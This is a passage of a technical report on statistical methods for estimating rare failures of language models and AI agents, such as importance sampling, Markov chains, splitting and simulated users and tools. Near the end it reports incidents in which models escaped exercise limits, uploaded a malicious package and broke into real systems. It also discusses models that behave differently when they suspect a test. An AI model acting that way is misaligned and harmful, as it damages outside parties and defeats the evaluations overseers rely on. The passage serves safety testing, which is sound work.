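The test covered 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In 246 of the events, one chosen token appeared in a text of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. In another 63, a simple profanity classifier gave the text a high score, and in the remaining ten, three tokens appeared together.

Yang and colleagues chose token events because they can measure their probabilities independently. They generate an ordinary text and, at every position until the token first appears, add up the probability that it would come next. The average of these sums is exactly the probability that the token appears. Each text adds a small positive amount even if the token never appears, so the researchers could measure one-in-a-billion events to within roughly 1% using about a million ordinary texts. They can use the same texts for every token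 in the vocabulary. This shortcut makes importance sampling unnecessary for these events, and the researchers did not let the methods under test use it. It doesn't work for harmful answers, because a judge has to read the whole text to decide whether it is harmful.

A method counted as accurate if its estimates came within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time, a much looser standard than the 20% margin of the lane-change study. To meet it, crude Monte Carlo only has to sample the event once, which takes $3/P$ samples by the rule of three. The sample sizes below are for GPT-2 Small writing ten tokens. The first row averages ten tokens with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million.

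| Event | Probability | Ordinary outputs | Outputs from the proposal | Ratio of outputs | Ratio of compute, training included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token | see above | 87.3 million | 349 | 250,000 | 1,750 |
| "the", "was", "connect" in order | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090 | 35 |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 196 | 11 |
| "the", "was", "and" in order | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 12 | 0.017 |
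| "the", "was", "and" in any order | 1 in 150 | 455 | 256 | 1.8 | 0.007 |

The factor of 250,000 excludes the 38,400 outputs used for training. Including training, the estimate took about four minutes on one graphics processor, while crude Monte Carlo would have taken four and a half days.

Gains for the three-token events are much smaller, mostly because those events are more common. For "the", "was" and "connect" in order, crude Monte Carlo needs 36 times fewer outputs than for the rare single tokens, while the proposal needs about three times as many. When the words may come in any order, the proposal needs about 12 times as many as for a single token, because it has to cover all six orders in the right proportions.

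In the last two rows, the method took about 60 times as much compute as ordinary sampling for the ordered words and almost 150 times as much for the unordered ones, including training. Training one proposal takes about as much compute as generating 50,000 ordinary outputs on either model, so at the factor-of-ten standard the method saves compute only for events rarer than about one in 20,000. It would not save compute for a harmful answer with a probability of one in 10,000, the rarest kind that Angell's comparison could confirm. Each prompt and each kind of failure also needs its own training run, whereas one steered proposal served all 313 requests.

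The method also worked on longer texts of 50 tokens, where the proposal needed 1,103 outputs for events in the same range of probabilities, compared with 92 million for crude Monte Carlo. The product of ratios that makes long drives difficult has only 50 factors here, whereas it would have hundreds for many chatbot answers. Gemma-2, the larger model, needed 1,445 outputs at ten tokens, about four times as many as GPT-2 Small, possibly because its vocabulary is five times as large.

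### Rewriting one text many times

A tester can also leave the model alone and search among its texts. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted a method that physicists use to study rare changes in molecules. It is a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which each text depends only on the one before:

1. The program takes a finished text, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending.
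2. It scores the new text with a surrogate $\phi$, such as how hard the text is to read.
3. If the score has risen, it keeps the new text. If the score has fallen by $\Delta$, it keeps the new text with probability $e^{-b\Delta}$ and otherwise returns to the old one.

Run for long enough, the chain draws texts from the distribution

$$q_b(y)\propto p(y\mid x)\,e^{b\phi(y)},$$

which is the kind of skew that Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling applied to prompts. The bias $b$ controls its strength. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 is unknown, so the program runs chains at several strengths and works out the constants from the scores that neighbouring chains have in common. It then combines all the texts with importance weights.

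Dorman and colleagues tried this on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and estimated how often a 100-token story would be very hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens per method, the chains reached scores with probabilities orders of magnitude too small for ordinary sampling to reach. Doubling the chain length still changed some of the estimates for the rarest scores by nearly 100%, so these are probably right only to an order of magnitude.

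The readability formula counts letters per word, so the hardest texts the chains found were stories in which a character's name ran on as "Trurururururur", rather than sophisticated prose. A failure indicator built on such a formula would measure the rate of long nonsense words.

Yang and colleagues later ran the same method on their token events, where they knew the right answers. They allowed it 128,000 texts per event and, by their accounting, 1.38 times the compute of their own method.

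| Token | True probability | Share of texts containing it: Markov chain | Estimate: Markov chain | Share of texts containing it: trained proposal | Estimate: trained proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mere | $6.2\times10^{-4}$ | 0.10% | $6.0\times10^{-4}$ | 62% | $6.2\times10^{-4}$ |
| atten | $1.1\times10^{-5}$ | 0.007% | $7.4\times10^{-6}$ | 17% | $7.5\times10^{-6}$ |
| iminary | $1.8\times10^{-6}$ | 0 | 0 | 31% | $2.4\times10^{-6}$ |
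| sembly | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ | 0 | 0 | 35% | $9.4\times10^{-8}$ |
| soDeliveryDate | $1.4\times10^{-8}$ | 0 | 0 | 26% | $1.3\times10^{-8}$ |

The Markov chain found no events with probabilities below about one in 100,000. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its small steps, which may never reach an isolated group of texts, and warn that the chain can still pass the usual convergence checks when this happens. The bias may also simply have been too weak. The table shows that, across all the chains, it made "mere" only 1.7 times as common as in ordinary texts. The researchers used the same bias settings for every event and did not tune them. A stronger bias might have found more events, but the chain would also have rejected more of its new endings.

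### Splitting and merging unfinished texts

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) also draw every token from the original model. They save effort by choosing which unfinished texts get more continuations.

Suppose the program starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses them all after a few tokens. It sorts them into 98 that look harmless and two that look risky, then gives each group 50 places. It keeps about half the harmless texts, each with a weight of $0.98/50 = 0.0196$, and copies the two risky texts until there are 50, each with a weight of $0.02/50=0.0004$. The copies then diverge because the model draws new tokens at random for each one. After several such rounds, the estimate is the total weight of the answers that end in failure. If there is only one round and the only failures are five answers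 from the risky group, the estimate is $5\times0.0004=0.002$.

The estimate is unbiased however badly the program sorts the texts. Take a text with weight $w_i$ in a group with total weight $W$ and $n$ places. Each place goes to that text with probability $w_i/W$ and carries a weight of $W/n$, so the expected total weight of its copies is

$$n\cdot\frac{w_i}{W}\cdot\frac{W}{n}=w_i.$$

Each text's weight stays the same on average, and there are no token ratios to multiply because the original model writes every continuation. As in multilevel splitting, the drawback is reduced variety. For example, fifty copies may come from only two different openings.

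Sorting well still matters for precision. A harmfulness score is of little use for the first few words of an answer, because they may not indicate what follows. Liu and colleagues therefore group these short openings by similarity in the model's internal activations and switch to the score later.

In their main test, TinyStories-33M continued a story about a girl and an old cabinet, and a classifier labeled the continuation as toxic or not. The true probability of a toxic continuation was about one in 80,000, and each estimate used 14,336 samples. The gain over ordinary sampling ranged from a factor of 0.18 with random grouping to 2.16 with the best grouping, where a factor below 1 is a loss. Sorting by the score alone gave 0.38.

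These gains are ratios of variances. Liu and colleagues give no gain for the rival methods in the test, but the published spreads imply about 0.6 for the steering method of Angell and colleagues and about 0.5 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Both therefore did worse than ordinary sampling on this prompt, although steering had saved a factor of 10 to 20 in tests by Angell and colleagues. The exact figures mean little because a few very large estimates can dominate such variances, but a proposal that works well on one task can evidently fail on another.

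The paper also reports that the average of its best estimates came within 1–4% of the true value. This closeness is partly luck, because single estimates varied by more than 1.6 times the true value, so even an average over 40 runs is uncertain by about a quarter. The estimate of the true value is uncertain by a similar amount, because it comes from a million ordinary samples that included only about 13 toxic stories. The clearest benefit is that the best version missed the event entirely, and so gave an estimate of zero, in only about 3% of runs, whereas ordinary sampling with the same budget would do so in about 84%.

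On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the method's estimates were closer to the reference values than those of the other methods in all three categories shown in the main results, with errors of 14%, 16% and 26%. But the harmful answers were not very rare, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. In the two categories where they were most common, ordinary sampling with the same 1,024 samples would have given an estimate at least as stable.

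The main advantage of splitting may be that its samples remain useful when the definition of harm changes. Companies and regulators revise these definitions, and a proposal distribution designed for the old definition may rarely produce outputs that only the new one includes. After generating their samples, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which made the event about 6.6 times as common. They then recalculated every estimate from the old samples. The steering estimate was 58% too low. The best splitting estimates stayed within about 2% of the reference, because those samples had come from the original model and included mildly toxic stories in their true proportions.

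### Judges, model size and access

Exact base probabilities don't help if the failure indicator is wrong. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million tries, and its judge flags one in 10,000 harmless answers. A perfect estimate of the flagged rate would be about 101 in a million, and almost all of those flags would be false alarms. The judge can also miss harmful answers, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that the judge doesn't detect.

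Importance sampling does make false alarms easier to correct. A proposal distribution that often produces failures might yield a few hundred flagged answers, which people could read, and each answer keeps its weight after a reader relabels it. Ordinary sampling would have to generate millions of answers to yield as many flagged ones. Readers can't find harmful answers that the judge passed as safe unless they also check a sample of the answers it passed.

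The profanity and token events avoid most of this problem because a program can detect them without judgement. They also have unusually good surrogates. The probability of the word "connect" is a nearly perfect guide to texts that contain it, but nobody has an equally direct measure of how close an unfinished answer is to giving dangerous advice. The one-in-a-billion result therefore shows that, with excellent guidance, a trained proposal can cover the many ways a very rare event can occur, but not how well the method works with the vaguer guidance available for real harms.

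All the tested models are small by the standards of 2026. The largest, Phi-4, has about 14 billion parameters, and the tests at probabilities of one in a billion used models with at most 2.6 billion. Much of the reason is the computation needed to check the answers. Each method has to repeat its estimate many times for every event, and Yang and colleagues ran their models about 25 million times, on batches of 128 texts, for the token events alone. Angell and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, which write far more tokens.

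Steering a model or retraining a copy requires its parameters, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish for their leading models. The companies could run these tests themselves or let an outside evaluator run them. A tester without the parameters can still use the basic Markov chain or the version of splitting that sorts texts by their score. Both need only the model's text, but the service must let the tester submit the beginning of an answer for the model to continue.

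## Applying the method to an agent's run of many steps

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools. It reads a request, runs a command or sends a message, sees what comes back and decides what to do next, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Only part of such a run comes from the model. Let $x$ be the task, together with everything in place when the run starts, such as files and passwords. Let $a_t$ be the model's action at step $t$, $o_t$ the observation that follows (a file's contents, an error message, a user's reply) and $h_t$ everything that happened before step $t$. The probability of the whole trajectory is a product of three factors:

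$$p(\text{trajectory})=\underbrace{p_{\text{task}}(x)}_{\text{task}}\;\underbrace{\prod_t p(a_t\mid h_t)}_{\text{model}}\;\underbrace{\prod_t p_{\text{env}}(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)}_{\text{environment}}.$$

Each action is a string of tokens, so a tester with the model's parameters can compute the middle factor exactly. But nobody has a formula for how often people give an agent a particular task or how often a server returns a particular error.

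### What cancels from the weight

Suppose the tester draws actions from an altered model $q$ and leaves everything else alone. The task and environment factors then appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the importance weight, and they cancel:

$$w=\prod_t\frac{p(a_t\mid h_t)}{q(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

In the traffic tests it was the other way round. The tester altered the traffic, and the car's own decisions cancelled.

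Because of the cancellation, the tester doesn't have to know the probabilities of the tasks and observations, but the runs still have to contain them in their true proportions. If a simulator supplies the observations, the estimate is the agent's failure rate in the simulator. The simulator also has to be accurate in more situations than it would for the original model, because the altered model often reaches situations that the original hardly ever does, such as the moments after a destructive command.

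If the tester changes the tasks or the observations instead, the weight includes their likelihood ratios. The numerator of each ratio is how often that task or observation occurs in real use, which somebody has to measure.

### A deleted database

An invented example shows how much depends on this choice. An agent maintains test databases for a software company. In one run out of 1,000, someone has left the credentials for the production database, which holds the customers' data, where the agent can find them. In one run out of 100, a misleading error message suggests that the database is corrupt and needs rebuilding. When both happen, the model deletes the production data one time in 100. It never does so otherwise, and the two circumstances are independent, so the failure probability is

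$$0.001\times0.01\times0.01=10^{-7}.$$

The credentials belong to the task factor, the error message to the environment and the deletion to the model.

Now the tester puts the credentials in half of the runs and the error in half of the runs, independently. A quarter of the runs contain both, so 1,000 runs yield about 2.5 deletions. Each has a weight of

$$\frac{0.001}{0.5}\times\frac{0.01}{0.5}=4\times10^{-5},$$

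and the estimate is on average $2.5\times4\times10^{-5}/1{,}000=10^{-7}$, as it should be. A test of 1,000 runs is still too small, because about one such test in 12 would contain no deletion at all. The table gives the number of runs needed for a 20% margin at 95% confidence, and compares this approach with three others.

| What the tester alters | Deletions per 1,000 runs | Weight of each | Runs needed | Frequencies the tester must know |
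|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (crude Monte Carlo) | 0.0001 | 1 | 960 million | None |
| The model, which now always deletes when it meets both | 0.01 | 0.01 | 9.6 million | None |
| Credentials and error, each now in half of runs | 2.5 | $4\times10^{-5}$ | 38,000 | Both |
| Credentials, error and model, which now deletes half the time | 125 | $8\times10^{-7}$ | 670 | Both |

Altering only the model reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of at most 100, because the credentials and the error still occur together in only one run in 100,000. Altering the circumstances reduces it by a factor of 25,000, but the importance weights then depend on two measured frequencies.

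If one of those frequencies is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too. Suppose the credentials are actually present in one run out of 100, so the true failure probability is $10^{-6}$. A tester who uses the old figure will still report $10^{-7}$, no matter how many runs the test contains. A tester who changes nothing, or changes only the model, avoids this error as long as the runs come from real use, because the credentials then appear at their true frequency.

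Two correct frequencies can also give a wrong answer if the circumstances are not independent. For example, people may give an agent production credentials mainly when something is already broken. If the misleading error appears in one of every ten runs with credentials, the true failure probability is again $10^{-6}$. Checking for this dependence takes far more data, because it takes about 96,000 runs to record 96 with the credentials, but 9.6 million to record 96 with both the credentials and the error.

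Putting both circumstances in every run would raise the yield to ten deletions per 1,000, but that proposal would give no probability to deletions that happen without the misleading error. The example assumes there are no such deletions, which a real tester couldn't do.

### Replaying real incidents

Researchers have begun to measure the last of the three numbers, the chance that a model does damage once the dangerous circumstances are in place. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reconstructs incidents in which agents destroyed data, such as a deletion during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI (using GPT-5.6-sol) and Anthropic's Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4.6), each worked through ten of these reconstructions three times, without a human approving their actions. In nine of the ten, neither agent caused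 harm in any of its 27 sessions. In the tenth, which involved placeholder files, both deleted files in every session.

Twenty-seven clean sessions are weak evidence about rare failures. They are consistent with an average failure rate of up to about 10% across the nine situations, and three clean sessions in any single situation are consistent with a rate of up to 63%. A model that deletes data one time in 100, as in the example, would pass all 27 sessions about three times out of four. A harmful session, like a crash on a test track, can't be used to estimate a failure rate in real use until someone finds out how often the situation arises there.

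### Two proposals for longer runs

Angell and colleagues sketch how to extend their steering method to a conversation of $n$ turns. If $c_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$ and $y_t$ the model's reply, the failure probability is

$$P=E\left[I\,\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(y_t\mid c_{1:t},\,y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid c_{1:t},\,y_{<t})}\right].$$

The first message comes from recorded data, each reply from the steered model, and each later message from a user simulator, usually another language model. The formula contains no ratio for the user because the same simulator writes the messages whichever model replies. This is therefore the case in which only the model changes, and the formula does not correct $P$ for errors in the simulated user. A simulated tool could take the user's place in the same formula.

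Most agents also reason at length before they act. Angell and colleagues point out that the weight must then include the probability of the reasoning as well as the answer, even if the judge reads only the answer. This adds many more token ratios to the product.

Yang and colleagues address the difficulty of training a proposal to produce failures when failure is a plain yes or no. A tester can check whether an agent's tool calls deleted important data, but if a run deleted nothing, there is no obvious way to score how close it came. The ideal score would be the probability that the run will end in failure, given everything so far. Computing it requires considering every possible continuation, and its value before the first token is the same probability the tester wants to estimate.

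They suggest rewarding a necessary step of the failure instead. If the failure is that an agent gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command, training could reward the delete command alone. Many runs would then contain the command without the permissions, but this only wastes samples.

The greater danger is again under-coverage. An agent could lose important data by deleting it, overwriting a table, or restoring an old backup over a new one. A proposal trained only towards delete commands might make the other two routes rarer than they were under the original model. Yang and colleagues warn that their penalty for departing from the original model can't bring back failures that the guide misses.

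Neither group tried its idea on an agent. Angell and colleagues tested single replies, and Yang and colleagues stopped at 50 tokens.

### Simulated users

Testers already use simulated users widely, but recent comparisons show that results with them can differ substantially from results with real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a public test of agents that look up and change orders or flight bookings. The same agent also did the tasks with each of 31 language models playing the customer. It failed in 36.4% of tasks with people and in as few as 22.2% with simulated customers.

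The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They gave all the details at once, were polite and seldom blamed the agent for its mistakes. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and wrote short messages 1% of the time, compared with 29%. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect what they had learned, it resembled people less overall.

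Training a model to imitate users may help, but the evidence conflicts. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, cites work in which such models lowered the apparent performance of assistants, and treats this as a sign of greater realism. Zhou and colleagues also saw lower success rates with specialised simulators, but attributed them to the simulators playing the user's role poorly. For example, one simulator sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

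No single correction factor would fix the estimates. When Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, changed only the model that played the user, the agent's success rate varied from 67% to 76%. They then had people play the user on 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 31% of the time with participants in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded 39% of the time. Part of this pattern may be chance, since five simulated runs per task are too few to show that the agent will always fail at a task.

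The true distribution also depends on who the users are. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated users matched the second group less closely, with an average gap of 20 percentage points, compared with 12 for the first.

Even a realistic simulated user can stray from the assigned task. *UserProxyBench* (2026) checks whether simulated users follow the instructions that define their role, and finds violations in nearly a quarter of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes.

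All these studies measure common failures, such as a wrong refund. A rare failure may depend on behaviour that simulators hardly ever produce, such as an impatient user who replies "just fix it" to a request for confirmation. The tester could make simulated users say this more often, but calculating the weight would then require knowing how often real users say it, and a simulator can supply only the probability of its own messages.

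### Simulated tools

Running an agent on real systems would remove the need to simulate them, but the test could then cause the harm it is meant to predict. The risk is greater if the tester has altered the agent to fail often.

Simulators also tend to be least accurate when reproducing errors. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, an office-software suite, with 50 recorded interactions with the real tools, half of which failed. Simulators built only from the tools' documentation returned generic error messages, while those built from the tools' observed behaviour reproduced the server's specific codes and formats. In the database example, a simulator built only from documentation would probably never produce the misleading error, so the estimated failure probability would be zero.

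Small errors in single responses add up over a run. *EnvSimBench* (2026) scores language models as simulators one step at a time, comparing each response with the correct answer from a program. If a simulator got 99% of its responses right, about 63% of runs with 100 tool calls would still contain at least one wrong response.

OpenAI has run the most direct test of whether simulation predicts failure rates. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations from an earlier model, removed the last reply and had a new model write a replacement. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and compared the counts with what happened after release. This is crude Monte Carlo with past conversations as the base distribution. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026),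 the median error was a factor of 1.5, but the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, a 21-fold error that was their largest for this model. To locate the error, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so that neither the model nor the mix of conversations differed from real use. Most of the error remained, so the simulated environment caused most of it. They estimate that with a perfect environment the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect that the main cause was a difference in how they ran the model, which they have since fixed.

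OpenAI also replayed full agent runs, using about 120,000 trajectories from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. A language model simulated the tools' responses. It could be given access to the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A second model was then shown one real and one simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one. The second model wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

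That is a good result for typical runs, but the test is a weak check on rare ones. Suppose a simulator is perfect except that it never produces the misleading error, which appears in one real run out of 100. An ideal judge would identify the real run in the 1% of pairs where the error appears and guess in the rest, so it would mistake the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's simulator has this fault, but we couldn't detect it from the score.

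The aids would also help less with importance sampling. Williams and colleagues note that the original run is a poorer guide when the new model takes a substantially different path, and a model altered to fail often would be designed to take such paths. If the model deleted files in the copied code, the simulator could run the command and show the true result, but it would have to make up the response if the model deleted a remote production database. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous cases more often, and correcting for it, to reach rarer failures, but they leave this to future work.

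### Long runs and slow failures

A single run of a coding agent can include hundreds of tool calls, so the importance weight for an altered model's run could be a product of tens of thousands of token ratios. As on long drives, the tester has to leave most steps unaltered. This is easy in the database example, because a program can detect the credentials and the error message and alter only the next action, which keeps every other ratio at 1.

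Some failures build up without any such moment. Suppose an agent ruins a company's records only if it makes the worse of two equally likely choices at each of 20 different steps. The probability is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. Altering one choice can at most double it. If the tester raises the chance of the worse choice to 90% at all 20 steps, 12% of runs fail, each with a weight of

$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^{20}\approx7.8\times10^{-6},$$

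and about 700 runs are enough for a 20% margin. Spreading the alteration over many steps is therefore no obstacle in itself, provided the tester knows which steps matter. If the tester skews 100 irrelevant choices in the same way, the formula of Chatterjee and Diaconis implies that the number of runs needed grows by a factor of about $10^{22}$. For traffic, positions and speeds identify the steps that matter. Agents have no equally general measure of danger.

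Splitting, as in the method of Liu and colleagues, avoids the product of ratios. For a slow failure, the tester could copy the runs with the most bad choices so far. Copying an agent's run means copying its files, databases and simulated users, which is possible in a simulator but not on live systems. The tester also needs a score that measures the drift while each choice still looks harmless.

The damage may also appear only after the run has ended. An agent that switches off a backup today may cause a loss next month. One that saves a false note to its memory may repeat the mistake in many later runs, which are then not independent trials. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and related systems. Only 14 dealt mainly with whether a system's behaviour stays acceptable over time, compared with 105 on behaviour in general.

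### Who decides what counts as failure

Whether a car has crashed is rarely disputed, but a deleted table may be a disaster or exactly what the user asked for, and the database looks the same in both cases. Mirto and colleagues observe that agents often have goals such as "escalate appropriately" or "use tools safely", which depend on context. A failure indicator for an agent therefore has to include someone's judgment of what the agent was allowed to do.

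Judges can disagree widely about whether a run succeeded. τ-bench counts a task as a success if the database ends in one prescribed state. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the human customers considered 71% of the runs that failed this check successful, and 33% of the runs that passed it unsuccessful or only partly successful. The customers are not necessarily right, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the shop's rules forbid. The shop and the customer would measure different failure rates for the same agent.

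The choice of what counts as failure also determines whether failures are rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) counts actions that go beyond what the user asked of a coding agent. Checking the finished task would miss many of these actions. On system tasks, agents created unrequested test scripts or drafts in up to 79% of runs. On file-management tasks, they changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs. If such actions count as failures, a few hundred ordinary runs are enough to measure the rate, and importance sampling is unnecessary.

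In the database example, the tester could count every attempt to delete production data, including those that fail for lack of credentials. If the model makes the attempt equally often with and without them, the measured rate rises from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-4}$, and crude Monte Carlo would need about 960,000 runs instead of 960 million. The tester could estimate the rate of attempts without knowing how often the credentials are available, but would need that frequency to convert it into a rate of lost databases.

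## Situations that cannot be listed and models that recognise a test

In the deleted-database example, the tester already knew that stray credentials and a misleading error message were dangerous together. Agents also fail in circumstances that nobody thought to test, and an importance-sampling estimate leaves those failures out. A model may also behave differently when it identifies its situation as a test, and the test would then measure behaviour that seldom occurs in use. These two problems are the best reasons to doubt that the vehicle method carries over to agents.

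If the proposal distribution gives a situation no probability, the tester never draws it and never calculates a weight for it. This problem is easy to avoid for a language model's outputs. Angell and colleagues require the proposal to be able to produce every output the tested model can, and blending some of that model into the proposal at each token guarantees this. The same method can't add situations that nobody has described, because a simulator produces only the files, tools, users and errors that someone built into it. Similarly, a traffic simulator can't produce a kind of road user that its designers left out.

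If $u$ is the share of real runs that take place in unlisted situations, the failure probability is

$$p=(1-u)\,p_{\text{listed}}+u\,p_{\text{unlisted}}.$$

Testing can measure $p_{\text{listed}}$ as precisely as the budget allows. A tester can estimate only one of the other two numbers, $u$, without having seen the situations.

### The Good–Turing estimate

The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a log contains $n$ runs, and $N_1$ kinds of situation appear in it exactly once, then

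$$u\approx\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

If a company sorts 10,000 logged runs of an agent into kinds and finds 40 kinds that occur only once, an estimated 0.4% of future runs will be of a kind not yet in the log.

To see why this works, take one run out of the log and check whether its kind appears anywhere else. If it doesn't, that run would have been new to someone who had only the other 9,999. This is true of exactly 40 of the 10,000 runs. In symbols, if kind $i$ makes up a share $\pi_i$ of real runs, then

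$$\frac{E[N_1]}{n}=\sum_i\pi_i(1-\pi_i)^{n-1},\qquad E[u]=\sum_i\pi_i(1-\pi_i)^{n}.$$

The two sums differ by one factor of $1-\pi_i$, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, by less than $1/n$. The estimate also gives the right answer for Koopman's car with 100,000 kinds of surprise. About 990 of its 1,000 surprises would be of a kind seen only once, so 99% of the next surprises should be of a new kind.

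The estimate doesn't cover $p_{\text{unlisted}}$, the danger of the new situations. Suppose the company has simulated every kind of situation in its log and estimated a failure probability of $10^{-7}$. With 0.4% of runs still unlisted, the true probability could be anywhere from about $10^{-7}$ to 0.4%. If one unlisted run in 100 ends in failure, the true probability is about $4\times10^{-5}$, or 400 times the estimate.

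Even a log with no one-off kinds could be missing some kinds of situation. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, a kind that makes up three runs in 10,000 has a 5% chance of not appearing in a log of 10,000 runs. To show by counting alone that unlisted situations add less than $10^{-7}$ to the failure probability, the company would need about 30 million logged runs. Crude Monte Carlo would need the same number of runs, with no failures, to show that the total failure probability is that low. Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs needed, but not the number of logged runs.

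The count also depends on how finely the company sorts its runs. In the database example, 10,000 runs would include about ten with the credentials and 100 with the misleading error, so the log would seem complete if the company sorted by single circumstances. But the two coincide only once in 100,000 runs, so a log sorted by pairs would probably lack the one pair that matters. If the company sorted by every detail, each run would be its own kind and the estimate of $u$ would be 100%. Traffic researchers have a natural way to describe an encounter, by positions and speeds, but agent testers have no agreed equivalent.

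### Changes in users, tools and permissions

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the next run comes from the same distribution as the logged runs. Mirto and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour can drift as its memory fills, its software changes and people reorganise the work around it. They conclude that testers have to keep collecting new evidence after deployment.

If the company gives its agent a payment tool and 5% of runs use it, at least 5% of runs immediately involve unlisted situations, while the estimate from the old log is still 0.4%. Permissions can matter more than tools. In the database example, production credentials were present in one run out of 1,000. If an administrator supplies them to every run, the failure probability rises from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-4}$, even though the model and its behaviour have not changed.

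The tester can correct for the credentials by reweighting the old test runs, as with a vehicle's operational profile, but has to run new tests for the payment tool. Traffic changes too, but a city takes months to build a new junction, while an agent's owner can connect a new tool in an afternoon.

### Four incidents that no test anticipated

In 2026 Anthropic's own testing produced a case of this kind. The company disclosed three incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in a longer assessment in September. The models were working on "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve secret data. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because an outside partner had misconfigured the exercises.

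Anthropic describes what followed:

- Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target.
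- An internal research model concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet and broke into an outside system. It stopped once it had worked out that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

Anthropic had tested its models on many cybersecurity exercises, but never on one that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. It says it found no warning of misalignment this severe in its pre-release audits. A comparison of two versions of Mythos 5 shows how little those audits could detect. Anthropic trained both during development, but only one practised on tasks designed to teach it to respect boundaries. The version without that practice scored slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, by no more than the usual variation between training runs.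 Employees found it more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the practice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

The failure was common once the situation existed. When Anthropic rebuilt the exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package, in 82% of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs in separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately switched on internet access. A few dozen ordinary runs of the right exercise would have exposed a problem that a million weighted runs of the existing exercises might have missed.

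Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other internal work for similar cases and found only the same four incidents, which comprise seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The same tendency therefore appears extremely rare in one set of runs and almost routine in another. Neither figure is a failure rate in ordinary use, and Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the necessary conditions, such as an impossible task or ambiguous permission, arise there.

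Whether the incidents count as a new kind depends on whether one classifies them by behaviour or by situation. Anthropic regards the behaviour as a severe form of two tendencies it had already reported, recklessness and a bias towards convenient conclusions. But the situation was new, and a tester needs a list of situations to build a proposal distribution.

### Behaviour that depends on whether the model suspects a test

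Importance weights correct for how often a case occurs, but they work only if the case is as likely to end in failure in the test as in use. This condition did not hold for Volkswagen's engine software, which detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers programmed that behaviour deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise a test without anyone having intended it.

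Let $s$ be the share of runs in which the model treats its surroundings as a test. Let $h_T$ be its failure probability in those runs and $h_R$ its failure probability in the rest. Then

$$P=s\,h_T+(1-s)\,h_R.$$

The share $s$ is high in a test and hopefully low in use. Suppose it is 95% in the test and 1% in use. The table shows two invented models.

| | $h_T$ | $h_R$ | Rate in the test | Rate in use |
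|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves better when it suspects a test | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.006% | 0.099% |
| Behaves worse when it suspects a test | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.11% |

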